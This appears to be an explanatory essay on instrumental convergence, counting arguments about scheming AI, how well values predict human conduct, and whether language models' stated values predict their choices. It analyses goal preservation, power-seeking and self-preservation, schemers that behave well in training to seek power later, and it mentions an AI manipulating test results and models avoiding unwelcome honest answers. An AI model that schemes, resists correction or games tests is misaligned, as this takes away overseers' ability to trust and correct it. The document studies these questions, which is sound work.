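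A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she'll lose the goal and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing the button is necessary.

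Southan and his co-authors accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of the means to finish painting the wall, for instance by throwing away her brushes. But they think the case is different when the means she lacks is the goal itself, because the wall stays unpainted only after she has stopped wanting to paint it. The critic answers that neglecting a necessary means is what makes someone irrational, whether or not she still has the goal when the failure comes. That seems right if Marian cares on the first day how the wall will look on the second.

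Another participant distinguished two ways in which an agent might evaluate its future. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at time *t*, it might try to maximise the expected value of either

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

where *V<sub>0</sub>* stands for its present values and *V<sub>t</sub>* for the values it will have at time *t*. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for a hundred days, or switch to making cakes after the first day. Judged by its present values, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 10. Judged by whatever values it has at the time, it loses nothing by switching if cakes are as easy to make. It would do even better to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy.

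Expected utility theorists usually assume that agents judge the future by their present values, and such agents will tend to protect their goals, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does. Southan says the argument isn't a prediction about what agents will do, and accepts that there could be other reasons to expect AI systems to preserve their goals. But anyone who predicts that an unfamiliar agent will protect its goals is assuming something about how it evaluates the future.

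### Useful, but worth pursuing?

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue these things from the fact that having them would help. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, even though being one might help him achieve his ends, because he would rather have the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly says that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that something that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole.

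The inference can fail even for an agent with a single goal. Gallow imagines one that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would only delay the milk.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would pursue them anyway. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the agent's desires.

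Thorstad also distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity. Many people want a monthly salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly any seek control of the world. Showing that an unknown agent would want some resources is therefore not enough to show that it would seek that much power.

### Two doors

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the idea of convergence precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent has to choose between a red door and a green door. The red door leads to a single end state, A. The green door leads to a corridor where the agent can choose between B, C and D. We don't know how rewarding the agent finds each state, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the green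 door with probability 3/4.

The rewards needn't be independent. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest number behind the green door. Turner and colleagues use this kind of reshuffling to say what "most" reward functions favour. If A is the state of being switched off, most of them favour staying on.

This result depends on several assumptions. The agent knows where the doors lead and always picks the best option. The rewards belong to states of the world, there are finitely many states, and the agent adds up the rewards it receives over time, giving later ones less weight. Our prior treats the states alike, so swapping the rewards of A and B doesn't change how likely an assignment of rewards is. The agent is patient enough not to choose A just because it gets there sooner, and both doors are equally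 safe.

We can see how much the last assumption matters by making the green door risky. Let the rewards be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The green door works with probability *s*, and otherwise the agent gets 0. If *M* is the best reward behind the green door, the agent chooses green when A's reward is less than *sM*. Since A's reward is uniform, the probability of this is *sM* for any given *M*. The average of the highest of three uniform draws is 3/4, so

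$$P(\text{green}) = s \times E[M] = \tfrac{3}{4}s$$

If the green door works two times out of three, the agent is equally likely to choose either door. If it works half the time, the probability that the agent chooses it is only 3/8. So keeping options open can be useful for most goals even when the risk leads most agents not to do it.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He asks whether such an agent, if perfectly rational, would be more likely to choose some options than others. He proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. So across the whole range of possible desires, we can find only biases towards certain choices.

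In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent whose values are unknown is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He doesn't find biases towards the other items on Nick Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, such as survival or acquiring resources. Even the biases he finds may be weak, since he counts an agent as biased towards an option if the probability of picking it from *n* options is above 1/*n*.

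Chance can affect how likely an agent is to choose an option, even when its values are unknown. Suppose an agent can have prize A for certain, prize B for certain, or a coin toss between prizes C and D. We draw its utilities for the four prizes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two draws, which is less likely to be very high or very low than a single draw. The agent chooses the coin toss only if it is worth more than both A and B, which has probability 7/24, or about 29%. It chooses each certain prize about 35% of the time. If A were the only alternative to the coin toss, the agent would be equally likely to choose either.

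A bias towards having more choices differs from a bias towards survival, though the two may favour the same option. For example, an agent choosing between a century in a sealed box where it can do nothing and one day in a well-stocked workshop would survive longer in the box but have more choices in the workshop.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents would seek power, which he understands as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function can be ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. This gives some support to the claim about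 survival, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. The same reasoning applies to free information, which the agent can always ignore.

In practice, nearly every choice closes off some possibilities, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that when neither option includes the other, no measure of power can predict in every case which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, and a game show with four prizes illustrates it. A contestant can take a veto ticket, which lets her rule out one prize and gives her one of the other three at random. Or she can take a nomination ticket, which gives her a prize of her choice with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

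| | Veto ticket | Nomination ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three prizes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one prize worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are her expected utilities. Someone easy to please takes the veto and someone hard to please nominates a prize, whichever prizes they happen to like. So even if we have no reason to think that she likes one prize more than another, we can't predict which ticket she'll take unless we know something about how her utilities are spread out.

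Two contestants who want different prizes would both be happy to have a ticket that let them choose any prize. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty "absolute power". It gives every agent at least as much expected utility as any other situation, and being close to it is nearly as good. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. It may be of relatively little use for predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet life.

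An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

### From possible to equally likely

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal is possible, but these calculations require a probability for each goal. The traditional way to assign those probabilities is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named and criticised in 1921. Under this principle, we should consider possibilities equally probable if we have no more reason to expect one than another. This works well enough for a die, which has six similar faces, but goals don't come already divided into similar possibilities that we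 can count.

Suppose A, behind the red door, is a button, and B, C and D, behind the green door, are thimbles made of brass, tin and silver. If each object is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite is behind the green door with probability 3/4. If each kind of object, button or thimble, is equally likely to include the favourite, the probability is 1/2. Then we discover that the room behind the red door contains nine buttons in different shades of blue, rather than one. Only three of the twelve objects are behind the green door, so counting objects gives a probability of 1/4.

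The surveyor would care about the shades of blue, but someone who just wants something to roll across a table might not. To know how to count, we would have to know which differences the agent cares about, and that is part of what we're trying to find out.

The same problem arises with quantities, as Bas van Fraassen showed with an example about a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that a machine's goal is to build a steel cube with sides of up to 2 metres. If every length is equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that the intended cube has sides of no more than 1 metre. Those are the same cubes as the ones with a volume of no more than 1 cubic metre, so if every volume up to the maximum of 8 cubic metres is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. We have no reason to treat lengths as equally likely rather than volumes.

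Sometimes we can't treat all goals as equally likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. A machine's goal could be to make exactly one paperclip, or exactly two, or exactly three, and so on without end. If each of these goals has the same positive probability, the total exceeds 1, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero.

A flat prior can lead to predictions, like the 3/4 for the green door, which is another problem for someone who says that values are unpredictable because they are all equally likely. She could avoid these predictions by counting whole histories, as Rohin Shah did with the robot that twitches at random. Suppose the agent can tap the wall once, twice or three times in the red room, and each counts as a separate history. There are now three histories behind each door, and the probability is back to 1/2. But she had to choose a way of counting that makes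 the agent unpredictable.

### Counting the goals of trained systems

Some arguments about AI risk also rely on counting possible goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the worry that training might produce a "schemer", an AI system that behaves well in training only because it wants power later. In a simple version of the argument, many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for other reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer.

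Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that a similar argument would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. Suppose a network has learned the correct answers to some yes-or-no questions and we ask it ten new ones. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to answer them, all consistent with perfect answers in training, and only one is completely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance, yet trained networks often do much better. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a final goal that training could fill with almost anything.

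Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that they should have counted the programs or network settings that would produce each pattern of answers, rather than the patterns themselves. Simple patterns can come from many more settings than complicated ones, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He thinks a case for expecting schemers can still be made this way. Carlsmith's own version is more cautious. Since there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, he thinks we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to expect training to avoid it.

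Hubinger's reply answers the comparison with ordinary learning, but it leaves the argument with little support from the number of possible goals. To use the argument, we need to know which goals are simple for a network to represent and which ones training tends to reach. Carlsmith's version gives a reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how likely scheming is.

Gallow thinks it is reasonable to expect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the other things it could want. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

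### Predicting one particular agent

Even when instrumental convergence applies to an agent, it doesn't let us predict the steps the agent will take. Bostrom warns that an agent could pursue survival or resources in ways that wouldn't occur to us, so we might expect it to protect itself without knowing whether it will hide, bargain with us or make copies of itself.

The 3/4 probability for the green door is the proportion of possible agents that would choose green, not how often any one agent does. An agent that likes A best goes through the red door every time. If we see an agent choose red once, and we know that its rewards are fixed and that it always picks the best option, we should expect it to choose red again. Similarly, we'd learn more about the stranger on the bus by hearing him ask for the flea market than from any list of things that are useful to passengers in general.

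## How well do people's values predict what they do?

The stranger who asks for the flea market will probably get off there, but he might fall asleep, or meet a friend on the bus and go for coffee. Many people who say they want to exercise or give to charity don't. Psychologists have measured how closely people's behaviour matches what they say they care about. Some study attitudes, meaning how favourably a person regards something. Others study values, which here means broad aims, such as security or tradition, that people rate for importance on a questionnaire. When a forecast based on these answers fails, the person may not have acted on their values, or may have described them inaccurately.

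### Attitudes and later behaviour

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared people's attitudes with their actions. He concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be weakly related or unrelated to behaviour than closely related to it, according to *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017). His conclusion caused a dispute among researchers, many of whom studied attitudes because they expected them to explain behaviour.

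Later reviews were more encouraging. They mostly use the correlation, a number *r* that is 0 when two measurements have no straight-line relation and 1 when one rises exactly in line with the other. *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled the results of 88 studies in a meta-analysis. It found that attitudes predict later behaviour, and predict it better when people are certain of them, hold them steadily and have direct experience of the thing in question. The link also looked stronger in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, perhaps partly because people like to sound consistent.

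A much larger meta-analysis, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covered 797 studies. The average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.41 when the behaviour was of average difficulty and people felt average social pressure to do it. The correlation was weaker when the pressure or difficulty was greater. An older review, *Attitudes and behavior*, concluded that the correlations are large enough to suggest that attitudes matter, but too small for anyone to measure attitudes instead of behaviour.

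### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

Suppose people in a town walk an average of 60 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them walk between 40 and 80 minutes. Suppose also that their attitudes to walking correlate at 0.4 with how much they walk.

Take a woman whose attitude is one standard deviation above average, which makes her keener than about 84% of the town. Our best guess is that she walks 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 minutes. The standard deviation of our error is

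$$20\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 18.3$$

so there is a two-thirds chance that she walks between about 50 and 86 minutes. That range is nearly as wide as the one we would have given without knowing her attitude. Researchers describe this by saying that attitudes account for 16% of the variance, because 0.4² = 0.16.

We could also pick two residents at random and bet that the keener one walks more. With a correlation of 0.4, we would win about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if we guessed at random.

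The same correlation is far more useful for predicting what groups do. A hundred people as keen as this woman should average about 68 minutes, and a hundred people whose keenness is equally far below average should average about 52. Chance will usually move each average by only a couple of minutes, so we can be almost certain which group walks more. A town council planning footpaths could therefore learn a lot from a survey of residents' attitudes, even though the survey would hardly help anyone guess how much a particular resident walks.

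### Single acts and patterns of acts

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, thought that many researchers had measured attitudes that didn't match the behaviour they were studying. An attitude and a behaviour can each be described by target, action, context and time. In their review, they found strong relations only when the two matched closely on at least the target and the action.

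Davidson and Jaccard (1979) tested this by asking women about contraception and finding out two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitudes to birth control in general barely predicted this. Their attitudes to the pill predicted it somewhat better, their attitudes to using the pill themselves better still, and their attitudes to using it during the next two years best of all. A woman can strongly approve of birth control but not use the pill because she is trying for a baby or using another method.

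The drawback of more specific questions is that we have to know in advance which act we want to predict. A woman's answer about taking the pill won't help us guess whether she would vote to fund a clinic. Her general attitude might, and it could also help us predict dozens of other acts that nobody thought to ask about.

According to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a review chapter, general attitudes correlate well with patterns of behaviour, though not with specific acts. Some simple mathematics shows why. Suppose that concern for the environment has a correlation of *r* with each of *k* acts, such as recycling a bottle or taking the train, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of ρ with each other. If we put the acts on the same scale and average them, the correlation between concern and the average is

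$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With *r* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Number of acts averaged | Correlation with concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.58 |

Someone may drive on Tuesday because it is raining and throw away a bottle on Thursday because the bin is full. Chance circumstances like these strongly affect single acts but largely cancel out across fifty acts. The correlation therefore rises as more acts are averaged, but in this example it levels off at about 0.63, because the acts also share other causes that averaging doesn't remove, such as having money or living near a station.

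A neighbour who knows that somebody cares about the environment can reasonably expect that person to act more sustainably than average over a year, but will have little idea what they will do on a given day.

### Why some values predict conduct better than others

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, used three studies to compare a range of values with common, recurrent behaviours that express them. The strength of the relation varied a good deal:

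| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

One likely reason benevolence is in the bottom row is that other people expect us to be helpful whether or not we care much about it. If nearly everyone in an office signs a birthday card, we can't tell from the signatures who is kind. By contrast, nobody expects people to go skydiving, so those who do it are mostly people who want excitement. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* found that social pressure weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour, which fits this explanation.

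People's conduct can be predictable even when its correlation with their values is low. A correlation shows how well differences in people's values match differences in what they do. If everyone in an office signs a colleague's card, there are no differences in conduct for values to explain, but we can still predict from the custom that the next person will sign, without knowing anything about their values.

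Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, accept that most studies find weak to moderate relations between values and behavior, but argue that the relations are stronger among people to whom a value is important. Two people who care little about tradition may give it slightly different scores even though neither ever goes to church. Among people who care about it a lot, a difference in scores is more likely to correspond to a difference in behavior. If this is right, an average over everyone understates how well we can predict a person's behavior from the few values that matter most to them.

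### When people change their intentions

An intention is closer to action than an attitude is, because a person who intends to do something has already decided to do it. McDermott (2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, which means intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behaviour. But the two could be correlated even if intentions had no influence on behaviour. For example, people who already run every week tend to intend to run next week, and they might run just as much out of habit.

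Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

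Psychologists often cite this as evidence of a gap between intention and action. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* also warns that a correlation doesn't show how much changing one variable will change behaviour. The warning is sensible, but here the correlational and experimental evidence agree quite well. If raising intention by one standard deviation raised behaviour by 0.53, raising it by 0.66 would raise behaviour by about 0.35. This suggests that much of the correlation comes from intentions affecting what people do, although the treatments may also have worked in other ways.

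The effect varies by behaviour. McDermott contrasts these results with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found that stronger intentions made less difference to physical activity. A later paper by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, covers 193 experimental tests that changed people's attitudes, their sense of what others expected or their confidence that they could do something. All three kinds of change had some effect on health behaviour.

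Habit explains part of the gap between what people value and what they do. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, found that intentions guide behaviour mainly when an act isn't well learned or when circumstances are unstable or difficult. Someone who has often done the same thing in the same setting can do it again without making a fresh decision, so their past behaviour can predict what they will do next. If a surveyor has taken the Saturday bus to the market for eleven years, his neighbour may predict what he'll do next Saturday better by looking at past Saturdays than by asking about his plans. If the market moved to another town, his old routine would no longer fit, and she would do well to ask him.

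### Ethics professors

Ethics professors are presumably good at moral reasoning, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that they didn't behave consistently better than other professors. They asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects what they thought of conduct such as eating meat, voting and answering students' emails, and what they did themselves. They also checked some of the answers against direct evidence. The ethicists were more likely to condemn eating the meat of mammals, but about as likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal.

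Sneddon (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Schönegger and Wagner followed the same method. On most topics the ethicists' opinions weren't stricter, and the non-philosophers tended to be the strictest. The ethicists did have the most demanding views on giving to charity, but the groups didn't differ consistently in what they did, except on vegetarianism. Both groups of philosophers had stricter views on vegetarianism than the non-philosophers, and the ethicists also behaved differently, with 24% reporting that they ate meat at their last meal.

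Knowing that someone teaches ethics therefore gives an observer little reason to expect more of them than of another professor. It would help more to ask whether they think eating meat is wrong, though in the earlier study even that would have misled her about some of them. (Motivational internalists can accept this, since a weak motive to avoid meat can lose to a strong liking for it.)

These comparisons are between professors, most of whom reason for a living, so they don't show how people with very little capacity for moral reasoning would behave. Most of the duties in the survey were also familiar ones, such as answering students' emails, which people can recognize as duties without training in philosophy. Skill in moral reasoning might make more difference where the right answer is hard to find, but the surveys hardly tested that.

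### Does believing in moral facts change conduct?

Whether a person believes there are moral facts might affect what they do, even if their skill in arguing about morality doesn't. Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested this near subway stations in Boston. One of the researchers, working as a fundraiser for a children's charity, stopped 138 passers-by. He asked 46 whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong" wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so "there are no absolute right answers to any moral questions". He asked the remaining 47 neither question. He then asked everyone for a donation.

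People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those who heard the anti-realist question or no question. The anti-realist question made no detectable difference compared with asking nothing. So if the result is sound, a reminder of realism increased giving.

Young and Durwin's second experiment was online, with 191 people in the analysis. They asked how much of $20 each person would give to a charity of their choice, but nobody had to pay:

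| Question asked first | People | Average gift | Would give something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 74 | $9.86 | 80% |
| Anti-realist | 58 | $7.32 | 90% |
| About online studies | 59 | $6.17 | 90% |

The realist group was again the most generous on average. A smaller share of them would give anything, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In Boston, the realist question had increased the number of donors. Online, it increased the average amount and the number of people willing to give the full $20. These are different effects, and with groups this small, either might not replicate.

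The fundraiser in Boston knew what he hoped to find, which could have affected how he spoke to people. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with fundraisers who didn't know the hypothesis. That partly answers the worry, but no one else seems to have replicated the study.

It is also unclear that the questions changed anyone's belief. In Boston all but one person agreed with whichever question they heard, and online 195 out of 200 people did. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, review evidence that most people are neither consistent realists nor consistent relativists, and treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative. In their own studies, people saw objectivists as more serious about morality and relativists as more tolerant. A passer-by who has just told a fundraiser that some things are simply wrong may therefore feel that he has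 presented himself as a serious person, and give money to keep up the impression. His views about moral facts might be the same as they were that morning. (Moss and colleagues found no effect, however, when they told people that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would judge their answers.)

The wording is also a problem. An expressivist could agree that some things are just wrong, since she would be expressing her disapproval of them. A realist could agree that culture shapes our values, because that is a claim about where values come from.

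Rai and Holyoak's experiments in *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (2013) point to harm from relativism rather than a benefit from realism. In the first experiment, people who read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation were more likely to cheat in a raffle than those who read an absolutist argument against it or those in a control group. In the second, people who read a relativist definition of morality were more willing to commit petty theft than those who read an absolutist one.

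The first experiment changed more than people's metaethics. Readers of the relativist text were asked to tolerate something most of them probably found horrifying, which might have made a little cheating seem trivial. Relativism also doesn't excuse the cheating, at least if right and wrong depend on one's culture, because the readers' own culture disapproves of rigging a raffle. There also doesn't seem to be an independent replication of this work.

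Researchers have had trouble reproducing the results of similar experiments. In a 2008 study, students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less than students who had recalled books from school. Twenty-five teams later repeated the study with a total of 5,786 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, the reminder had no observable effect on cheating among people who reported their own scores. In another study, doubts about free will led people to cheat, but five attempts to reproduce that result were largely unsuccessful. The experiments on realism used different prompts, so these failures don't refute them, but they are good reasons to wait for larger studies before relying on the realism results.

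Even if the effects are real, they would come from what people believe about moral facts and wouldn't show that any exist. A sign saying that a shop has cameras may deter thieves even if it has none, so a drop in theft wouldn't be evidence of cameras. Likewise, moral anti-realism could be true even if believing in realism made people more generous.

Such effects would also help an observer, who could ask people what they believe about morality and adjust her forecast. In Young and Durwin's online experiment, gifts varied less among people who had just agreed with the anti-realist question (standard deviation $6.22) than among those who had just agreed that some things are simply right or wrong ($7.98). Someone who guessed the group's average for each person would therefore typically have been further off with the realist group.

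## How well do an AI system's values predict what it does?

The surveyor says he likes blue buttons, picks them over green ones and spends his Saturdays looking for them, so it hardly matters which of these we call his values. The distinction matters much more for a language model, a system that learns from text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. Its "values" might be the answers it gives when asked what it cares about, the outcomes it picks when offered a choice, the written principles its developer trains it to follow, or a pattern in what it does.

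The values an AI system states can differ from those it acts on. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 16 values, and privacy came 14th for both. When the same models had to choose what to do in a series of dilemmas, privacy came first.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the answers vary, they usually asked ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

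They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of picking *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the average for *x* is 1 higher than for *y*, and both standard deviations are 1, the system should pick *x* about 76% of the time. This is a close relative of the noisy choice rule.

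This fit can fail, because a kayak counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative is, and only two numbers per outcome are available to explain choices across 124,750 pairs. If a system settled each pair by tossing a coin, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, under 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models.

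Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, but the result seems to hold up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices that seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for each combination of model and topic. Guessing would get about half right.

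A model's choices between outcomes are a good guide to its other choices between outcomes, but a weaker guide to the rest of its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases, while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 36.6%. The researchers then retrained the small model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. But after retraining, its open answers named the option with the highest utility only 30.0% of the time.

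Picking "A" also has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as in the earlier study. Wang and colleagues think the training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, so someone who knew only the developers' aims might not have expected them.

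### Does it matter how the question is put?

When a model has no clear preference, the order of the options can decide its answer. In a handful of close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it can give only two answers. A model that always answers "A" picks whichever outcome is listed first, so averaging over both orders gives each outcome a probability of one half. This averaging made the utilities fit held-out choices better, which supports the interpretation.

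But an observer who wants to predict a single answer shouldn't average. If she knows that the model answers "A" when it has no preference, and the kayak is option A, she can confidently predict the kayak, although the utilities give even odds.

Other changes made less difference. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of software code, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. The order of two similar outcomes can still change when the correlation across many outcomes is high. Questionnaires about culture may be less reliable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys attribute to models come from the models or from the design of the survey, and concluded that survey methods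 have significant limitations.

A single ranking may also be the wrong description. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found cycles that no one ranking could explain, and often got better predictions from a mixture of several rankings, each of them consistent. A model could work like the company board whose majority votes form a cycle. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

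- X, then Y, then Z
- Y, then Z, then X
- Z, then X, then Y

Suppose an AI system switches between three rankings, using each equally often: X over Y over Z, Y over Z over X, and Z over X over Y. It will then pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two times in three each. An observer who knew which ranking was in use could predict every choice, but one who didn't could do no better than two in three. This is consistent with the 94.4% figure, since a single ranking can be right most of the time and still miss a pattern in the remaining choices.

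The character a model plays may change how it ranks tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to predict which tasks it will choose. In two models, the probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but the scores flipped when a model played an evil character.

Asking how much someone values things is a harder test of consistency than asking which she would choose. If she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should want $10 to swap the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for judgements like these about a person's preferences, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The inconsistency is in the models' judgements about someone else's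 preferences, not in the models' own preferences, but it would affect an AI agent that used such judgements to shop for her.

### Asking a model, and watching it choose

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power. The questions covered 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic like work or religion. The models then chose between two written descriptions of actions, one in keeping with the value and one against it. For example, a model asked about work in India might disagree with social power and then pick "I make decisions for my team".

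Their main measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and here depends on how well the model's two kinds of disagreement match. If *D* is the number of cases where the model both disagrees with a value and picks the action against it, and *M* is the number of mismatches, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + M}$$

The average scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Random answers would score about 0.3. Yet only 14% to 19% of cases were mismatches by simple count. The scores are low partly because models agree with most values, which leaves few disagreements to match.

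Neither number tells us whether it was worth asking. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,421 mismatches in 7,392 cases, which with its F1 score implies that *D* was about 155. Adding the 36 cases where it agreed with a value but picked the action against it, it went against a value only about 190 times. We can do the same calculation for GPT-4o-mini and compare two ways of forecasting the action:

| | Wrong if we go by the stated value | Wrong if we always expect the action that fits the value |
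|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19% | about 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | about 16% |

The right-hand figures are rough because they treat an average F1 score as if it came from all the cases pooled. Still, the model with the worst score was the easier one to predict if we ignored its stated values, since it seems to have made much the same choices whatever values it stated. All seven models are now out of date, and choosing a description of an action is different from taking the action.

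Chiu and colleagues used more detailed situations. In one, an AI system discovers that another has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Each of the 3,000 dilemmas sets some values against others, and the researchers ranked the values by how often each model's choices favored them, much as chess federations rank players. This ranking's correlation with the one from direct questions was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the answers to direct questions were almost no help in predicting the models' choices.

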